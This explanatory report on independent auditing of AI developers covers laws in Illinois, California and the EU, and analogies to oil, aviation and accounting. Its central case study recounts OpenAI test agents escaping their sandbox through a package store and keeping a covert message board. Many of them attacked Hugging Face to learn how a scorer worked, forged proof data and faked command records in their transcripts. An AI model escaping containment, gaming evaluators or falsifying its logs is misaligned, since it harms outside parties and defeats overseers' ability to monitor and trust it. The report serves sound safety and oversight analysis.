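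The shortage also means a few organisations do most of the work. In 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's monitoring in March, helped test OpenAI's in the summer, investigated incidents involving both companies' models, tested Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This experience makes METR's staff better evaluators, but any mistaken assumption METR makes could go unnoticed at both companies, which would be a common-cause failure.

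AI models could do some of the reading. METR and Redwood had to hand much of the Hugging Face analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, so people still had to check their work. Embedded assessments may also draw staff away from testing models before release, at least until the organisations can hire more people.

### When a conclusion expires

METR and Redwood described OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system while they tested it, and their summary became public three months later.

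Suppose a developer changes its monitoring in some important way about once a month, at unpredictable times. The chance that an auditor's description is still accurate after *t* months is:

chance that nothing important has changed = e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average number of months between important changes. After three months, with *m* = 1, the chance is about 5%. If the rules on who can delay a release change only every two years on average, *m* is 24, and an auditor's description of those rules has an 88% chance of still being right. A report every three months is therefore frequent enough for the rules but too slow for the monitoring, which is a good argument for keeping evaluators on site.

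Reassuring audit findings become dangerous with age, although not every change makes a system worse. An old finding of a fault can still be useful to the staff who have to repair it. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They would also automate checks on the parts that change fastest.

When an audit's conclusion depends on an assumption, someone has to notice if the assumption fails. For example, an auditor might write that her conclusion holds only while the monitors cover every agent with access to the model's weights. If the developer then connects a new type of agent, its staff will know that day, but an auditor who has left will know only if they tell her. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices could see the change herself if she has access to the system where staff record it.

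## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, tier by tier

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts, so readers can trace what each tier of checks caught and missed.

### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

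The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only from an internal package store, which fetched it from outside. On 8 July they found a way to use the store to reach the internet and also began leaving each other messages in it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

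On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on its servers. Within 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

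Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's experience, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to forge the hidden data. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to examine their records and disqualify them. Many then attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the forged answers would have passed.

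### The first tier saw three warnings

On 9 July, one agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. It then got out through the package store, which needed outside access to work. An agent that could misuse the store could therefore get past both the sandbox and the network controls, so the two would not have counted as independent in a layer of protection analysis.

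The store had already caused trouble for two months. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the store during training | One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during ExploitGym | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
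| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the takeover, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt store | Restarted the tests on 7 July and missed the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Missed the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

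The alarm worked on 27 June, and staff traced the alert to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but an alert about hacking may have looked normal during a hacking test.

On 5 July the staff took the problem more seriously. They blocked the flaw that agents had used, removed a password that many research jobs had shared, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the store. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Tests resumed two days later, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent had reached an outside website. Similarly, the maintenance contractor at Buncefield kept getting the gauge to work again without finding out why it stuck.

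Ignoring the early warnings also affected the model itself. Unlike a stuck gauge, a model can get better at escaping when staff ignore the problem. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the store was open to misuse, and sometimes rewarded it for succeeding by forbidden means. In one training run, the model tried to probe its surroundings more often as training went on.

OpenAI did not act until an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The alert was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not about that attack. Staff began to stop the test at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

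Hugging Face was faster, catching the intrusion within days, largely by using AI to analyse it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it had also gone to the police.

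OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it discovered Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced some of these credentials because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the story.

### What the second tier had reviewed

OpenAI calls the ExploitGym runs routine testing and describes no internal review before they started. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but neither account names the approver or describes what they checked.

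The technical report mentions OpenAI's two main reviewing bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, only at the end. There, OpenAI describes their roles and says that its investigation and repairs went through its established safety governance. One or both bodies may have looked at the testing arrangements earlier, which a technical report could easily leave out. But a review before release would not have covered a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

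Nobody seems to have connected the warnings either. One team saw the messages in May, on-call staff saw them in June, and the leaders who handled the July failure did not know their significance. At an oil company, an expert from head office would be expected to notice that one piece of equipment had failed three times in six weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

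### Six days on site

No outside evaluator was checking OpenAI's test environments when the agents escaped. METR and Redwood Research began their trial of OpenAI's monitoring on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Their separate investigation of the attack began on the evening of 29 July.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

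The agreement left out the questions an auditor would normally start with. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs, the escapes during training in May, or the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July. METR had argued that an independent investigation should trace misbehaviour back to its cause in training and ask whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

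The investigators' view of the incident depended heavily on which records they had. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning, and later added about 200 more. The investigators suspected that these covered a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30%. On the third visit, they received about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by a simple search similar to one they had proposed.

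To check the larger set, they drew 100 messages at random and found the agents behind 99 of them in the set. If the sample was fair, the set almost certainly covers the agents behind at least 95% of the messages. They needed this set to discover that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts, so a report based on the first two visits would have missed one of the most serious findings.

They could not query the main research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and spoke with nine researchers.

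Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, and the model's summary did not clearly call this deceptive. The investigators said they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A different company's model might have been less likely to adopt the attackers' point of view, but people would still need to check its work.

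Their main conclusions were:

- Most agents that joined the attack wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI emphasised the search for solutions, which was also common.
- Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account.
- No agent tried to warn a human, and only three to six considered it.
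- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of commands. The investigators saw only small experiments, aimed at fooling the scorer.

The faked records matter for any future audit that relies on transcripts. The investigators found no sign that agents had erased earlier entries, but warned that they might have missed more skilful tampering.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about the draft. They stand by their findings, but investigators who depend on developers for access have an incentive to soften their criticism.

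### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began by shutting down the models involved. It reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but then found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July. A second person checking actions marked as closed would catch this kind of mistake.

| Change | Tier |
|---|---|
| Removing the package store and adding two separate network barriers around risky work | First |
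| Monitoring agents' reasoning during training and tests, with staff on call day and night | First |
| Having its own models regularly attack its research systems to find weaknesses | First |
| Training models against forbidden shortcuts, with limits that trigger a response during training | First |
| Deciding in advance which warnings staff must pass upwards, and who can pause or restart work | First and second |
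| Requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use | Second |
| Letting METR and Redwood investigate, and agreeing in November to host four assessors | Third |

Most of the changes are in the first tier, which is reasonable because the agents got out there. The network barriers are also more independent of each other than the old controls were. OpenAI wants each barrier to hold if the other fails, and wants to stop a hijacked service from changing its own network rules.

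OpenAI also found that its test agents were at least 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers' agents use. These experiments were preliminary and used an evaluation that OpenAI wrote after the attack, so they don't show how the agents would behave in a new situation. But better instructions are easy to add, and OpenAI could use them in tests that don't need a model at its most aggressive.

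The new monitoring seems faster, but the sandbox failed again on 20 September. The system detected that escape within 15 minutes, whereas the July escape went unnoticed for more than eleven days.

### Causes that recur

The agents that misused the store in May had also received tasks they couldn't complete, such as filling in a spreadsheet from online files when they had no internet access. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says it can't catch them all at the scale of its training. Developers should therefore expect some agents to look for a way out of the sandbox, and design it to contain them.

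Shared services are another recurring problem. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. A service that lets thousands of agents leave files for each other can spread one agent's discovery to all of them, even if each agent's own sandbox is sound.

The third is a setting that switches off a control without anyone noticing, as happened at OpenAI in September and on Anthropic's platform for contractors. A planted test could have found either fault earlier.

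A testing contractor could spread the same mistake to several developers. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving two organizations that test models, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, as separate from this one. Separate incidents can still have the same kind of cause. If one contractor builds test environments for several developers, each developer's reviewers will see only their own incident, so the contractor needs to tell all its clients when it finds a fault.

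### Whether another tier would have prevented the attack

The published record shows that staff saw three warnings and that OpenAI restarted the tests two days after the last one. Any claim about what a stronger second or third tier would have done is a judgement.

A second-tier reviewer would have had her best chance to intervene on 7 July. If she had seen the May report, the June alert and the July takeover together, she could have refused to restart the tests while agents could still use a store connected to the internet. She would not have needed to know about the next flaw in the store, which nobody had discovered yet. The precaution was feasible, since OpenAI removed the store from this work after the attack.

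She would also have needed the authority to refuse. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and management may have been reluctant to delay the tests over a problem that seemed fixed. At Texas City, reviewers had the information, but BP didn't act on it.

Outside evaluators would have had less time to act. The escape came 43 days after the first sighting, around 26 May, and 11 days after the alert of 27 June. If evaluators visited once every 91 days on a random date, the chance of a visit between the first sighting and the escape would be about 47% (43/91), and the chance of one between the alert and the escape would be about 12%. Evaluators who worked there permanently could have avoided this problem, but only if their agreement covered research tests and let them read incident reports.

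Outsiders might have done more good by finding the gap in the monitoring. Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on the coding agents its staff used and paid less attention to research tests. According to OpenAI, its expanded system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An outsider who persuaded OpenAI to close the gap in June could have given it time to stop the agents. But someone would still have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the on-call staff saw agents misusing the store and let the test continue.

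## Laws and agreements that require audits of AI developers

OpenAI invited the investigators who examined the July attack and agreed to the questions they would investigate. A law could require an audit without the developer's consent. In the United States, only Illinois has passed such a law, and its audits start in 2028. Other laws and agreements leave audits up to the company or have narrower requirements.

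| Instrument | Who needs an outside check | Measured against | How often | Who gets the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | The company's own framework and the law's publication rules | Yearly from 2028 | The public and two state bodies, with redactions | The state can sue for a fine |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, since both laws regulate auditors | State law | When a company wants an audit | The company | Nothing automatic |
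| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | Risks the Code names, with limits the company sets | Before release, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission can fine the company or restrict the model |
| White House accord | Six companies | What the company intended | Not stated | A committee of the company's board | The committee sees to repairs |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million the previous year.

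From 2028, each company must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a documented plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Each company must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models. An Illinois auditor could therefore ask about test environments like the one in the July attack if the company's framework covers them.

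The auditor must have worked with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read the material on site and can limit note-taking. According to Capitol News Illinois, lawmakers clarified the rules on auditors' qualifications and the protection of secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic, among others.

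The company still chooses and pays the auditor. Unlike the federal rule on chemical accidents, the act doesn't stop the auditor from taking a job at the company the month after the audit. The act also doesn't define a financial interest, so lawyers could argue over whether a joint business group, such as Anthropic's with Accenture, counts as one.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, but it decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Officials may therefore see only the published version, unless they can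 obtain the original in a lawsuit.

The act doesn't require the company to carry out the auditor's recommendations, and the state can't halt a model because of a bad report. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so it will probably worry more about the published report than the fine.

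New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers much of the same ground. But neither it nor California's existing frontier AI law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Auditing a company against its own promises

Suppose the fuel depot tests its overfill trip every four years, as its own procedures specify, while an industry standard calls for a test every year. The same depot would pass an audit against its procedures and fail one against the standard.

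The Illinois act mostly requires auditors to check whether a company keeps its own promises. Such an audit can still catch lapses, such as a promised classifier that has been off for months. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the act as a move from documenting safeguards to demonstrating that they work as intended. That description holds only if the safeguards the company intended are sufficient.

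This kind of audit also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because each precise promise is another one that an auditor could find broken. If a company keeps each promise in its framework with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, its chance of a clean audit is about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) with 50 precise promises and about 82% with ten.

The ten compulsory subjects limit this problem, and a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. But the act doesn't specify how strict the promises in a framework must be. It would have allowed Anthropic to remove its pledge to pause, as long as the company published an explanation.

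Legislators had a reason to let developers write their own frameworks, since outside standards for frontier AI barely exist and developers know their own models best. Lord Cullen made a similar argument for letting oil companies write their own safety cases. But Britain's offshore regulator has to accept the safety case before a platform may operate, while Illinois doesn't require anyone to accept a developer's framework.

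### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice mixes the two approaches. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The code also sets requirements for the quality of the tests, but the company decides how much of each risk is acceptable.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models as well as testing them internally, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies may use the second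 exception often because there are few qualified evaluators.

The outside evaluators examine the model, not whether the staff followed the rules, so their review is narrower than the Illinois audit. The results go into a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act it is based on is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

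### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 fits on one page. Its wording, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls on models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks the controls.
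3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Apart from the board committee, this is the oil industry's three-tier structure. The outsider must judge whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". OpenAI's monitoring before July could have passed such an audit even as agents escaped from a research test, because the monitoring wasn't mainly focused on research tests.

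The accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. They don't have to publish the audits, and the accord has no penalties, though it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). A new federal task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

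### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California's governor approved two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, which is nearly the reverse of Illinois's approach.

SB 813 creates a class of state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for granting and revoking this status. The organizations may charge the companies they assess a market-rate fee, and must report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

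The law gives companies a mild incentive to use audits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish two sets of audit standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, which has no commission, the agency will consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies.

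AB 1405 goes further. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must register with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, strike an auditor off the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned them from working for the company for a year after the audit.

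California will keep a register of auditors but will not require audits. Illinois will require audits but will not keep a register, so an auditor struck off in California could still look for work in Illinois. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft, would both require audits and regulate auditors. DLA Piper says the federal government would license the auditors that large developers hire.

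### The authority above the auditor

In older industries, an auditor's report can reach a regulator who can close the plant even if the company's board would rather keep it running. An American nuclear reactor can't run without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In Britain, the authorities must stop a chemical site from operating if its precautions against major accidents are seriously deficient. A British safety inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can issue a prohibition notice that takes effect at once, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend it.

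Some regulators also inspect the auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the accounting firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors review the files from selected audits to check whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

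Even oversight of auditors can fail. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, and they passed on confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

California's agency will be able to investigate registered auditors, but these laws give it no power to stop a model. Of the four arrangements in the table, only the EU's has that power behind it.

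### Boeing's certifiers

A regulator with all these powers can still rely too much on the company it regulates to exercise them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees certify much of a new aircraft on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees took part in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

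The MAX had a new system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to lower speeds. A review by aviation authorities from several countries later found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

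In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. The group left MCAS out of its final report, so MCAS was missing from U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, on a Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated afterwards that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China and European countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

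Delegating certification work to manufacturers can be reasonable. The FAA had done it for decades while flying became very safe, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. But the FAA no longer knew enough to notice when an important change had made its earlier review obsolete. AI evaluators face the same risk when a developer continues to train a model after they have tested it.

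In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators published, 39% of the certifiers who answered reported possible undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve certifiers individually and banning companies from interfering with them. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production and sent more inspectors to its factories.

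An Illinois auditor will be more independent than Boeing's certifiers were, because she will work for a different firm from the one she audits. But the FAA could demand Boeing's documents, whereas Illinois officials will get a redacted report and may have no staff who can tell whether the auditor asked the right questions.

### California sues OpenAI

In the most prominent enforcement case so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its testing of dangerous models. The case does not involve an audit requirement.

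IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes California's claim that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. California also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, which under state law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court had ruled on either claim when the article appeared.

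OpenAI reported that its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, so nobody disputes this. California still has to prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful and its statements misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's staff had seen three warnings, which supports that claim. But they had seen agents misusing a package store, and a judge may not think that this made an attack on another company foreseeable.

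According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents counts the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks on outsiders.

OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. It may be unfair to sue only OpenAI, but the fact that other developers have the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's testing was safe.

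California wants any profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found one violation in each of 80 incidents, a defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each person who saw a misleading statement. A court order would probably matter more than the money, since the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

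The complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Developers' lawyers will notice this and may advise their clients to publish less. A legal duty to publish audit reports would reduce the temptation to withhold information, though it might also lead companies to redact more.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

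In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets. Governments would set safety goals and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. Private regulators can match the industry's salaries and change their methods quickly, and having several makes it less likely that one regulator's blind spot will affect every developer.

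The firms would compete for clients, some of whom would prefer a lenient regulator. The government would have to tell a lenient firm from a good one, probably by repeating some of its work. It could also assign a firm to each developer and pay the firms from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Illinois will charge developers a share of the cost of running its act, and a similar charge could pay for auditors.

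Government inspectors have no clients to lose, can use legal powers, and can more easily work with secret information about weapons. But they are hard to recruit because few governments can pay an inspector $500,000 a year, even though a levy on a few large developers could easily cover the $15 million a year needed to employ thirty experts at that salary.

Governments also have their own interests. Investment in AI helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times, and half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. California still sued OpenAI, but a state in that position might hesitate to stop a model for several months.

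Federal review is also hard for the public to judge. An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access to models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the White House to release the confidential review framework. Outsiders couldn't tell what the government was testing for or what it would do if a model failed.

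Many of the arguments against compulsory audits are about timing. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are no agreed standards for frontier models yet. Checking a company's compliance with its own documents also takes time that experts could spend looking for unknown weaknesses in its monitoring. A clean report could also reassure people more than it should. California's governor warned of a false sense of security when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024 that would have required yearly audits from 2026, though his objection was to the bill's focus on only the largest models.

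The wait for standards might be long, however, because auditors develop them partly by doing audits. American laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits of listed companies' accounts. The accounting profession adopted its first formal auditing procedures only in 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million of inventory and money owed by customers. Its auditors had never gone to the warehouses to count the inventory. Such counts became standard practice after the scandal. Compulsory AI audits might improve in the same way, but a fault that the early auditors miss could do much more damage than a false set of accounts.
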